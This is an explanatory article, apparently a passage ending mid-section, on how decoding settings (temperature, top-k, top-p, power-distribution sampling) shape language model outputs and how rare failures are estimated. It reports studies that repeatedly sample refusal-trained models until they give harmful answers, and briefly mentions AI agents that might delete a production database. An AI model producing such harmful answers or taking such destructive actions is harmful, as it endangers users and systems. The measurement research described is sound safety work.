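# Sampled language model outputs: how decoding settings change them, and how their reliability and rare failures are measured

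## How sampled text is produced and what can be measured

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Other software picks one of those pieces, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because of this randomness, the same prompt (the text a user or another program sends in) can lead to many different outputs, and generating a single output shows only one of them. Some of the outputs may be wrong, or a few may be harmful, even when the rest are not.

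Researchers therefore treat a model's output as a random quantity. They estimate how often an answer is right, how much a test score would change if someone repeated the test, and how likely a harmful answer is when nobody has seen one yet. All three quantities depend partly on the sampling rule, which engineers can change without changing the model.

### From scores to a token

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

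$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. The resulting probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service assistant with a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
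|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.637 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 3.857 | 0.202 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.142 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.019 |

Up to this point no chance is involved, at least under controlled conditions. Chance enters with the decoding setting, the rule and parameters by which software chooses the next token from these probabilities. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, here lookup_order. In practice, even greedy decoding can give varying outputs on a shared server, for numerical reasons. A sampling rule instead draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. Numbers below 0.637 give lookup_order, those from there to 0.839 give escalate_case, those up to 0.981 give ask_clarify, and the rest give deny_request. Other parameters change the probabilities before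 the draw. Temperature divides the logits by a constant, while top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens.

Users cannot always set these parameters. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to AI models, lists temperature, top-k and top-p as ignored on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. By contrast, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that set one of these parameters to a non-default value. When the vendor fixes the decoding settings, a test measures the model and those settings together.

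### From tokens to whole outputs

Once the software has picked a token, that token becomes part of the text the model reads at the next step, and the probabilities change accordingly. The loop runs until the model produces a token that marks the end or the output reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product, which *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes as its starting point. For a prompt $x$ and an output of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$,

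$$p(y_1, \dots, y_L \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_L \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{L-1}).$$

If the toy assistant picks lookup_order with probability 0.637 and then ask_clarify with probability, say, 0.3, the two-token output has probability 0.637 × 0.3, or about 0.19. Both factors are probabilities after the decoding setting is applied, so changing the setting changes the output probabilities.

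The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as an output gets longer. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 in 10^20, even though nothing about it is odd. Almost any particular long output is extremely improbable, so testers learn very little from asking whether one exact output is rare. It is more useful to ask about large groups of outputs that have something in common.

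### Events and failure probability

A group of outputs that share a property is called an event, such as all outputs that give a wrong answer or all outputs that contain a forbidden string. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an event by a function that returns 1 for every output with the property and 0 for every other output. The failure probability is the probability that one output, sampled for a fixed prompt under a fixed decoding setting, falls in the event. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all outputs in the event.

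This quantity has several names. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query risk. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls it "harmful reachability" and makes the length limit explicit, which matters because a longer output has more chances to go wrong.

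The toy assistant is small enough for the full sum. Suppose outputs are two tokens long and the failure is that deny_request appears anywhere. Of the 16 possible outputs, 7 contain it. Four of them start with it, and together they have probability 0.019, whatever comes second. For the other three, suppose that deny_request follows lookup_order with probability 0.010, escalate_case with 0.002 and ask_clarify with 0.005. The failure probability is then

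$$0.019 + 0.637 \times 0.010 + 0.202 \times 0.002 + 0.142 \times 0.005 \approx 0.026.$$

More than a quarter of this failure probability comes from outputs that begin harmlessly. Greedy decoding would show none of it, since it gives a single output probability 1. The failure probability under greedy decoding can therefore only be 0 or 1.

Nobody can compute the sum for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, sequences of ten tokens, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10^30 years. Yang and colleagues give the same order of magnitude for GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They also consider computing, for each unfinished output, the probability that it will eventually end in the event, and working back to the start. This still requires intractable sums, because each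 of those probabilities is a sum over all possible continuations, and the probability at the start, before any token exists, is the failure probability itself.

A single exact output is an exception. Jones and colleagues note that one pass through the model gives its probability, because the tokens are known in advance and the software only has to read off each token's probability and multiply them. If that output belongs to the event, its probability is a lower bound on the failure probability, but the bound may be very loose, since a model can usually express the same harmful content in many ways.

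The remaining option is to draw outputs and count failures, which is called plain sampling or naive Monte Carlo. Angell and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, and five openly available models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they took one greedy output and then 10,000 sampled outputs at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same greedy score as Llama-3.1-8B but reached 63.9% after sampling, a difference that the greedy test did not show.

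These percentages are the share of requests that produced at least one failure, so they do not mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually complies. A request with a failure probability of only 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 draws. The experiment suggests that many failure probabilities that look like zero in an ordinary test are in fact small positive numbers.

### One prompt and many prompts

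A failure probability is defined for a single prompt, and the failure rate is the average of that probability over a stated distribution of prompts, such as the questions in a benchmark or the requests a company expects from its customers. The rate has no clear meaning unless the distribution is stated, and the choice of distribution can change the rate greatly. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

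The average also doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose two systems each receive the same two prompts equally often. The even system fails on each prompt with probability 5%, while the uneven system fails on one prompt with probability 10% and never on the other. Both have an average failure rate of 5%. But someone who sends the same prompt 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure from the even system with either prompt. With the uneven system, the chance is 88% for the bad prompt and zero for the good one. Blocking the bad prompt would remove all the failures in the uneven system, but blocking either prompt in the even system would remove only half of them.

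Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of variation with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Score each output 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The variance of a single score is then the average variance within prompts, which comes from the draw of tokens, plus the variance between prompts, which comes from their different failure probabilities:

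| System | Within prompts | Between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (5% and 5%) | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Uneven (10% and 0%) | 0.0450 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |

A tester who draws one output for each prompt in a large pool of such prompts would see about 5% failures from either system. Telling the systems apart requires drawing several outputs for the same prompt.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of a statistical guide from the US standards agency, compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on "Penguins in a Table" than on "Formal Fallacies", but the questions in "Penguins in a Table" differed more from each other. NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty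 only to the latter.

Safety failures may commonly be spread unevenly across prompts. Jones and colleagues report that much of the risk in deployment frequently comes from the few prompts most likely to cause failures, and a small test set can easily miss all of them.

### Why one in a million matters

The expected number of failures is the number of requests times the failure rate. At a rate of one in a million, a system that answers a billion requests has an expected 1,000 failures. Clustering doesn't change this number, because expected values add even when failures depend on each other. At the same rate, a test of 1,000 independently drawn outputs would contain no failures 99.9% of the time.

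A billion requests is a realistic number. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports the company's own count, and one request from each user would be enough. Angell and colleagues use a smaller example of a million requests a day with one failure per million requests, which gives one failure a day on average. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%. How much this matters depends on the failure. A thousand clumsy sentences among a billion answers are not a serious problem, but Yang and colleagues consider even one-in-a-billion failures worth estimating for AI agents that act on their own and might delete a production database.

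### The judge

All of these quantities require a judge, which is the person, program or model that labels each output as a success or a failure. A few lines of code can label outputs exactly when the failure is a forbidden string. Whether an output is "harmful" or "wrong" is a matter of interpretation, so the judge becomes part of the definition of the event. In the StrongREJECT experiment, the judge was a model that scored outputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or above counted as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would have defined a different event with a failure probability at least as high.

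Language models used as judges add their own variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent wordings of a judge's instructions on a small sample of ten questions, with 20 trials per question for each of two judge models. The wording affected how often the verdict flipped between trials, and for several questions it reversed the majority verdict. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that wording mattered mainly in combination with the judge. Wording on its own explained less than 0.5% of the variance in a safety score, while its combination with the judge explained a further 12.4%, which means that a rewording shifts different judges' scores by different amounts. The choice of judge explained 43.8%, far more than anything else.

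Sampling can contribute more variance than judging, depending on what the experimenter varies. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), generating new outputs from three recent models produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rerunning the same panel of judges. Because the panel stayed the same, this comparison measures how consistent the judges are with themselves, whereas Messing measured how much they differ from each other. Messing also used only one saved output per prompt and model, so that study cannot isolate the variance from sampling tokens.

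How much each source adds to the variance also depends on the property being scored. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.56% of the variance in originality to repeated sampling and 36.43% to the prompt. For the quantity of output, repeated sampling accounts for 33.70% and the prompt for 4.22%. No source seems to be the largest in every case, so a tester has to measure each one in the setting being tested. Testers have more to track with AI agents because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, live databases, web pages and other tools can return different results to identical requests.

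When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. Among a billion outputs there would be about 1,000 real failures and 100,000 false alarms, so counting every flagged output as a failure would overstate the failure rate about a hundredfold.

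## Temperature since 1985 and what it does to tokens and whole outputs

The term temperature comes from physics. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann described how likely a system such as a gas is to be in each of its possible states when it exchanges heat with its surroundings. A state with energy $E$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature in suitable units. Low-energy states are more probable than high-energy ones, but the difference shrinks as the temperature rises.

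Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, applied this formula to a neural network. Each unit is either on or off and stands for a hypothesis, for instance about what an image shows. Weighted links encode which hypotheses support or contradict each other, and the network's energy measures how badly the current combination violates these constraints. A simple search for a good combination lets each unit switch to whichever state gives the lower energy. This search can stop at a combination that no single switch improves, even when a much better one exists.

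To escape from such traps, Ackley and colleagues let the units choose at random, adapting a method that Metropolis and colleagues had introduced in 1953 for simulating physical systems. If turning a unit on would lower the energy by $\Delta E$, the unit turns on with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta E/T}},$$

where $T$ is "a parameter that acts like temperature". For $\Delta E = 1$ the probability is 0.98 at $T = 0.25$, 0.73 at $T = 1$ and 0.56 at $T = 4$. The paper recommends starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually, so that the network first finds a good region and then a good combination within it.

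This rule is the softmax function for two options with scores $\Delta E$ and 0, after dividing both scores by $T$. Decoding software does the same with one score, or logit, for each possible token, so a logit corresponds to a negative energy. But a Boltzmann machine updates its units repeatedly until the network reaches equilibrium, where the probabilities of its complete states follow Boltzmann's formula. Decoding software samples each token only once and applies temperature to one token at a time, so the probabilities of whole outputs generally don't follow that formula.

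### The effect on a single token

With temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ this gives the model's original probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials. It follows that $e^{z_i/T} = Z^{1/T} p_i^{1/T}$. The factor $Z^{1/T}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

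$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}, \qquad \frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}.$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. This also raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$, whatever the other tokens are.

Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.90, 0.07, 0.029 and 0.001. At $T = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so the software squares each probability and divides by the sum of the squares. At $T = 1.5$ the exponent is 2/3.

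| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.773 |
| Second token | 0.006 | 0.070 | 0.141 |
| Third token | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.078 |
| Rarest token | 0.0000012 | 0.001 | 0.0083 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.06 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Divergence from T = 1 (bits) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Temperature changes the rarest token's probability most in relative terms. The most likely token is 900 times as probable as the rarest at $T = 1$, 810,000 times at $T = 0.5$ and about 93 times at $T = 1.5$. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 makes the rarest token nearly 6,800 times as probable, while the most likely token loses less than a quarter of its probability.

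Entropy measures the uncertainty of the draw. It is 0 bits if one token is certain and 2 bits if all four are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of $\log_2(\text{new probability}/\text{old probability})$ over tokens drawn at the new temperature. The divergence is about the same at $T = 0.5$, which makes the rarest token about 800 times less probable, as at $T = 1.5$, which makes it 8 times more probable, so a tester can't tell from the divergence alone what has happened to rare tokens.

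Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability at a given step. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. As $T$ grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely.

A real vocabulary has a long tail of unlikely tokens, which together can matter more than any one of them alone. Suppose one token has probability 0.95 and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.05 equally, so each has probability $10^{-6}$. At $T = 1.5$ each of the others has a weight of $(10^{-6})^{2/3} = 10^{-4}$, so together they weigh 5, against 0.97 for the leading token. The tail's share of the probability rises from 5% to 84%. At $T = 1.2$ it is 34%. Truncation rules such as top-p remove most of this tail before sampling.

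Small changes at each step also add up over an output. If every step of a 200-token answer had the same token probabilities as the four-token example, the chance of drawing the rarest token at least once would be 0.02% at $T = 0.5$, 18% at $T = 1$ and 81% at $T = 1.5$.

### Rescaling tokens and rescaling whole outputs

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable tokens more probable, but it does not always make the most probable whole outputs more probable.

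Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely endings, and after B there is only one. The single output that starts with B has probability 0.4, and each output that starts with A has probability 0.06. There are two ways to apply $T = 0.5$:

| | Original | Rescaling each token | Rescaling whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that start with A, together | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
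| Each output that starts with A | 0.06 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| The output that starts with B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.82 |

At $T = 0.5$, ordinary temperature sampling weights A by 0.6² and B by 0.4² at the first step, which makes A more likely. The ten endings that follow A stay equally likely. Rescaling whole outputs instead gives the ten outputs that start with A a combined weight of 10 × 0.06² and the one that starts with B a weight of 0.4², which makes B more likely. So ordinary sampling at this temperature lowers the probability of the most probable output. At $T = 0.1$, each output that starts with A has a probability of about 0.098 and the output that starts with B has about 0.017, which reverses their original order. Greedy decoding always picks A.

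The two methods differ because they normalise differently. Both raise the probability of an output to the power $1/T$. Rescaling whole outputs then divides all the results by one constant. Ordinary sampling divides at every step by the sum of the rescaled weights at that step, which depends on the tokens so far. After A the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and after B it is 1. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies the weight of every output that starts with A by ten. The two methods agree only in special cases, such as when these sums are the same along every path or when $T = 1$.

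Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling each token at low temperature is not, in general, the same as rescaling the probabilities of whole outputs, and they call the belief that it is a common misconception. They say low-temperature sampling favours tokens with many mediocre continuations, while rescaling whole outputs favours tokens with a few very probable ones. They argue that the second tendency suits reasoning problems, where an early step can look attractive on average but lead to no good solution.

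### Sampling from the whole-output version

The whole-output version, which the literature calls the power distribution, is easy to define and hard to sample from, because its constant is a sum over all possible outputs. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a descendant of the same 1953 method that inspired the Boltzmann machine. The algorithm keeps a current output and repeats three steps:

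1. Pick a random position in the current output.
2. Generate new text from that position onwards, which gives a candidate.
3. Replace the current output with the candidate, or keep the current output, according to a probability that depends on how likely the model considers each of them.

The third step uses only the ratio of the two outputs' weights, so the unknown constant cancels. It also corrects for how likely the software is to generate each output from the other.

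In the A and B example at $T = 0.5$, suppose that each candidate is a completely new output from the unmodified model. The acceptance probability is then the candidate's probability divided by the current output's, or 1 if the ratio is larger than 1. The algorithm always accepts a move from an A output to the B output, but accepts the reverse move with probability 0.06/0.4 = 0.15. After many repetitions, B is the current output 82% of the time, which matches the table.

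Real outputs have too many tokens for this algorithm to work well when it starts from scratch, so Karan and Du build the output in blocks of 192 tokens and run ten rounds of candidates after adding each block. They use an exponent of 4, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.25, and also generate candidates at temperature 0.25. The result is approximate because ten rounds don't guarantee that the algorithm has reached the target distribution.

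They tested three small open models on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems), among other benchmarks. They compared their method with ordinary low-temperature sampling and with reinforcement learning, a form of further training that here rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems. The figures are the percentage of problems solved with one final answer:

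| Model and test | Unmodified model | Low token temperature | Whole-output sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
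| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Whole-output sampling beats low-temperature sampling in every row, but low temperature alone gives between three-fifths and four-fifths of the improvement over the unmodified model. Rescaling whole outputs adds another 3 to 15 percentage points. Its largest advantage over reinforcement learning, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is partly due to the reinforcement-learning model scoring below the unmodified model after being trained on mathematics.

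Karan and Du estimate that the method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens. By their formula, the multiplier grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so an answer of 3,072 tokens, their maximum, would need 40 times as many. Later work has focused on reducing this computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, by producing samples one token at a time. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the power distribution differs from the original mainly at a few positions where the model's predictions are uncertain, and concentrates the computation there.

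The accuracy gains may not carry over to other models and harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method, with the same exponent and number of rounds, to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, the method solved 13.75% on average, against 9.58% for ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 and 13.33% for greedy decoding. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it solved 10.00%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below the 11.11% of greedy decoding. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The repetition probably occurs because a model gives high probability to another copy of a phrase it has just repeated several times, so an algorithm that looks for probable outputs will sometimes find loops.

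### Measurements on generated text

Temperature also affects generated text indirectly, because each token becomes part of the model's next input. Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (*Before and After Temperature*, 2026) recorded the original and rescaled distributions at every step while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to 500 creative prompts. They generated one response of up to 300 tokens per prompt at each temperature of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5.

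At the two lower temperatures, the text stayed coherent and the distributions looked similar. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, was 1.19 at $T = 0.3$ and 1.92 at $T = 0.8$. But at $T = 1.5$, the number of tokens needed to cover 95% of the rescaled probability rose from about 1 to about 131. Parupudi and colleagues also took the smallest set of tokens that held 90% of the original probability at each step and measured how much of the rescaled probability stayed on it. The share was 100% at $T = 0.3$, 98.2% at $T = 0.8$ and 86.8% at $T = 1.5$.

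The figures for $T = 1.5$ probably understate the change by a wide margin. The software recorded only the 200 highest-scoring tokens at each step and calculated the statistics as if the others did not exist. In 88.4% of positions, the token drawn was outside those 200. If the software drew from the full vocabulary, the top 200 held only about 12% of the probability on average, so the original set of plausible tokens cannot have kept close to 87% of it.

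The distribution before temperature rescaling was also much wider at $T = 1.5$. At $T = 0.3$ and $T = 0.8$, a single token held 90% of this probability in at least a tenth of the positions of a typical response. At $T = 1.5$, even the most certain positions were far less certain. This is evidence for the indirect effect, in which a few odd tokens make the preceding text less coherent and the model then spreads probability over more possible next tokens.

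Two language models ranked the three responses to each prompt by creativity, with instructions to penalise incoherence. One ranked the $T = 1.5$ response last on 499 of the 500 prompts, and the other did so on all 500. Three human raters, all co-authors of the paper, agreed on a subset of 150 prompts. For every rater, the average ranks of $T = 0.3$ and $T = 0.8$ differed by no more than 0.05.

Parupudi and colleagues report that the width of the original distribution predicts the judges' ranking with a correlation of 0.918. The best of the usual measures, which included entropy and compressibility (a sign of repetition), reached about 0.75. Most of the 0.918 comes from identifying incoherent text. A score that ranked $T = 1.5$ last and tied the other two temperatures would already have a correlation of 0.87 with any ranking that had no ties and also put $T = 1.5$ last.

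### Is there a critical temperature?

Physicists have asked whether the change from coherent to incoherent text is a phase transition, like the one at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Strictly, a phase transition requires some statistic of the text to become singular at an exact temperature as the text grows infinitely long. Experiments can examine only finite texts, so they look for a trend as the texts get longer.

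Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, claim that there is such a transition near $T = 1$. For most of their measurements they generated 10,000 texts at each temperature with Pythia 160M, a small open model, without any truncation. They replaced each word by its part of speech and measured how much more often than chance two positions a given distance apart both contained a proper noun. In texts of 1,024 tags, this correlation behaved in three ways:

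- At $T = 0.4$ it levelled off at a positive value, so even distant parts of the text remained related.
- At $T = 1$ it fell as a power law, in proportion to the distance to the power −0.2. The distance has to grow 32-fold for the correlation to halve.
- At $T = 1.6$ it fell clearly faster.

They also added up the correlations over all pairs of positions and divided the sum by the length of the text. Below about $T = 1$, the result kept growing as the texts got longer, while above it the result settled at a finite value. The order at low temperature came from repetition, such as a text that repeated "The number of schools in the United States" over and over. The number of different repetition periods across the texts grew with text length.

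Nakaishi and colleagues found similar behaviour in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models trained on five other languages. It appeared only after roughly 100 training steps, which suggests that the model learns it from language. They conclude that natural language itself is near a critical point, partly because the model's predictions fit real text best at $T = 1$. That fit is weak evidence, because training adjusts a model to fit real text at $T = 1$ and would produce a good fit there with or without a phase transition.

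Other studies place the change at other temperatures or describe it differently. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes transition from meaningful text to nonsense at the same temperature. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the distribution of outputs changed fastest near $T = 0.02$ and $T = 0.5$ in one experiment, and that the result depended strongly on the prompt. The paper suggests that the change near 0.5 is a gradual crossover, because it also appeared in a model that draws words by their overall frequency, regardless of context.

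*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) questions how much one can conclude from a power law. Kühn and Rosenow built an artificial language that starts from a single symbol and replaces each symbol with two more, for ten levels. This gives sequences of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 16. Because they wrote the grammar, they could compute the exact probability of every next token and apply temperature to it without training a model. They measured the mutual information between the last token and earlier ones, which is how much knowing one token reduces the uncertainty about the other.

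Kühn and Rosenow found that the mutual information followed a power law at every temperature they tested. Higher temperatures reduced the mutual information and made it decline more steeply, but the change was smooth. They found no plateau at low temperature and no clear switch to exponential decline at high temperature. Grammars that forbade many combinations of symbols gave the same overall result.

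They explain this with the geometry of the tree. Suppose that each link in the tree multiplies the correlation between two symbols by 0.9. Doubling the distance between two tokens adds only about two links to the path between them, one up and one down, so it multiplies their correlation by 0.81. After ten doublings, a distance of about 1,000 tokens, 12% of the correlation is left. In a simple chain, where every token adds a link, 1,000 tokens would reduce it to about $10^{-46}$. A correlation that falls by a fixed factor with each doubling of distance follows a power law. Changing the temperature changes the factor, but the decline is still a power law. The calculation uses a simplified physical model, so it accounts for the trend but does not prove it for the grammar they sampled from.

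The result weakens the argument that power laws imply a critical temperature, but Nakaishi and colleagues have other evidence. The growth of the summed correlations is ambiguous, since a power law that decays slowly enough would also make them grow without limit. The plateau at low temperature is stronger evidence, because the artificial language has no such plateau. Hierarchical structure alone apparently doesn't make text repeat itself, so something else must cause the repetition in trained models. Nakaishi and colleagues leave open which feature of language is responsible.

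Kühn and Rosenow say that their work does not rule out a phase transition in real models. Their grammar has a fixed shape and a tiny vocabulary, and they measured a different quantity. At high temperatures, the signal also fell below the sampling noise so quickly that they had as few as three levels of the tree for fitting a curve. Measuring mutual information in texts from trained models, at the same temperatures and lengths, would make the two studies easier to compare.

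Even if the transition is real, it may have little effect on outputs of ordinary length. Nakaishi and colleagues note that some modern models rarely repeat themselves at temperatures well below 1. They suggest that text stays natural up to a certain length, that this length gets shorter as the temperature moves away from the critical point, and that for modern models it is longer than most tasks require.

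## Top-k and top-p since 2018 and the rules that followed

The softmax function never returns exactly zero, so a language model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense in context. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) mentions this as a possible reason why text sampled directly from a model can be incoherent. Even if all bad tokens together have a probability of only 0.001 at every step, an output of 1,000 tokens contains at least one of them with probability

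$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

One bad token can also lead to others. Lowering the temperature makes bad tokens rarer, but it also takes probability from good tokens other than the most likely one. Truncation instead sets the probability of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest.

### Top-k and top-p

Top-k sampling picks each token from the k most probable ones. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, used it with k = 10 for a model trained on about 270,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum. They found it much more effective than beam search, which looks for a highly probable whole output by keeping several partial outputs at each step. Beam search tended to produce short, generic text. Sampling from the full vocabulary of about 105,000 words sometimes picked a very unlikely word, a kind of mistake the model had not seen in training.

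Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p, which they called nucleus sampling. Top-p sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set $V^{(p)}$ whose total probability is at least $p$. If that total is $p'$, each token in the set gets the new probability

$$P'(x) = \frac{P(x)}{p'},$$

and all other tokens get zero. Top-k rescales in the same way.

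For the four tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.07, 0.029 and 0.001, top-p with p = 0.95 keeps two tokens, because the first token's probability is below 0.95 and the first two add up to 0.97. Rescaled to sum to 1, their probabilities become 0.928 and 0.072. Top-k with k = 3 keeps three tokens, with rescaled probabilities of 0.901, 0.070 and 0.029. Neither rule changes the odds between the tokens it keeps.

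Holtzman and colleagues compared these rules on GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. With each rule, they generated 5,000 continuations of the openings of web documents, each up to 200 tokens long. They argued that a good rule should produce text about as predictable to the model as human text is, so the best perplexity is the one closest to the human value, not the lowest. Repetition is the percentage of outputs that ended in a loop. HUSE combines human ratings with the model's probabilities to measure how hard it is to tell generated text from human text, and higher scores are better.

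| Rule | Perplexity | Repetition (%) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 | – |
| No truncation, T = 1 | 22.73 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| No truncation, T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

Top-p came closest to human perplexity and had the best HUSE score, but top-k with k = 640 was nearly as good. The poor result for k = 40 mostly shows that 40 was too small for this task. Holtzman and colleagues note that people rarely used values above 100. The HUSE scores for top-k and top-p come from slightly modified rules that gave the original distribution a weight of 10%. Without this change, both rules scored close to zero because truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, even though human raters liked the text.

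Because k is fixed, top-k drops many reasonable tokens when the distribution is flat and admits unnecessary ones when it is peaked, according to *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Top-p adapts to the distribution but has flaws of its own. In the invented cases below, "bad" tokens are ones that no competent writer would use.

| Distribution | Top-k, k = 50 | Top-p, p = 0.95 |
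|---|---|---|
| 1,000 good tokens with 0.001 each | Drops 950 good tokens | Drops 50 good tokens |
| One good token with 0.98; 20,000 bad tokens share 0.02 | Keeps 49 bad tokens, with 0.00005 in total | Keeps only the good token |
| One good token with 0.90; 20,000 bad tokens share 0.10 | Keeps 49 bad tokens, with 0.0003 in total | Keeps 10,000 bad tokens, with 0.053 in total |
| Two good tokens with 0.96 and 0.04 | Keeps both | Drops the less likely good token |

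In the third case, top-p has to go far into the tail to reach 95%, and top-k does much better. The 49 bad tokens that top-k keeps on peaked distributions hardly matter at temperature 1, since they have almost no probability, but they matter more at higher temperatures.

### Why truncation might help

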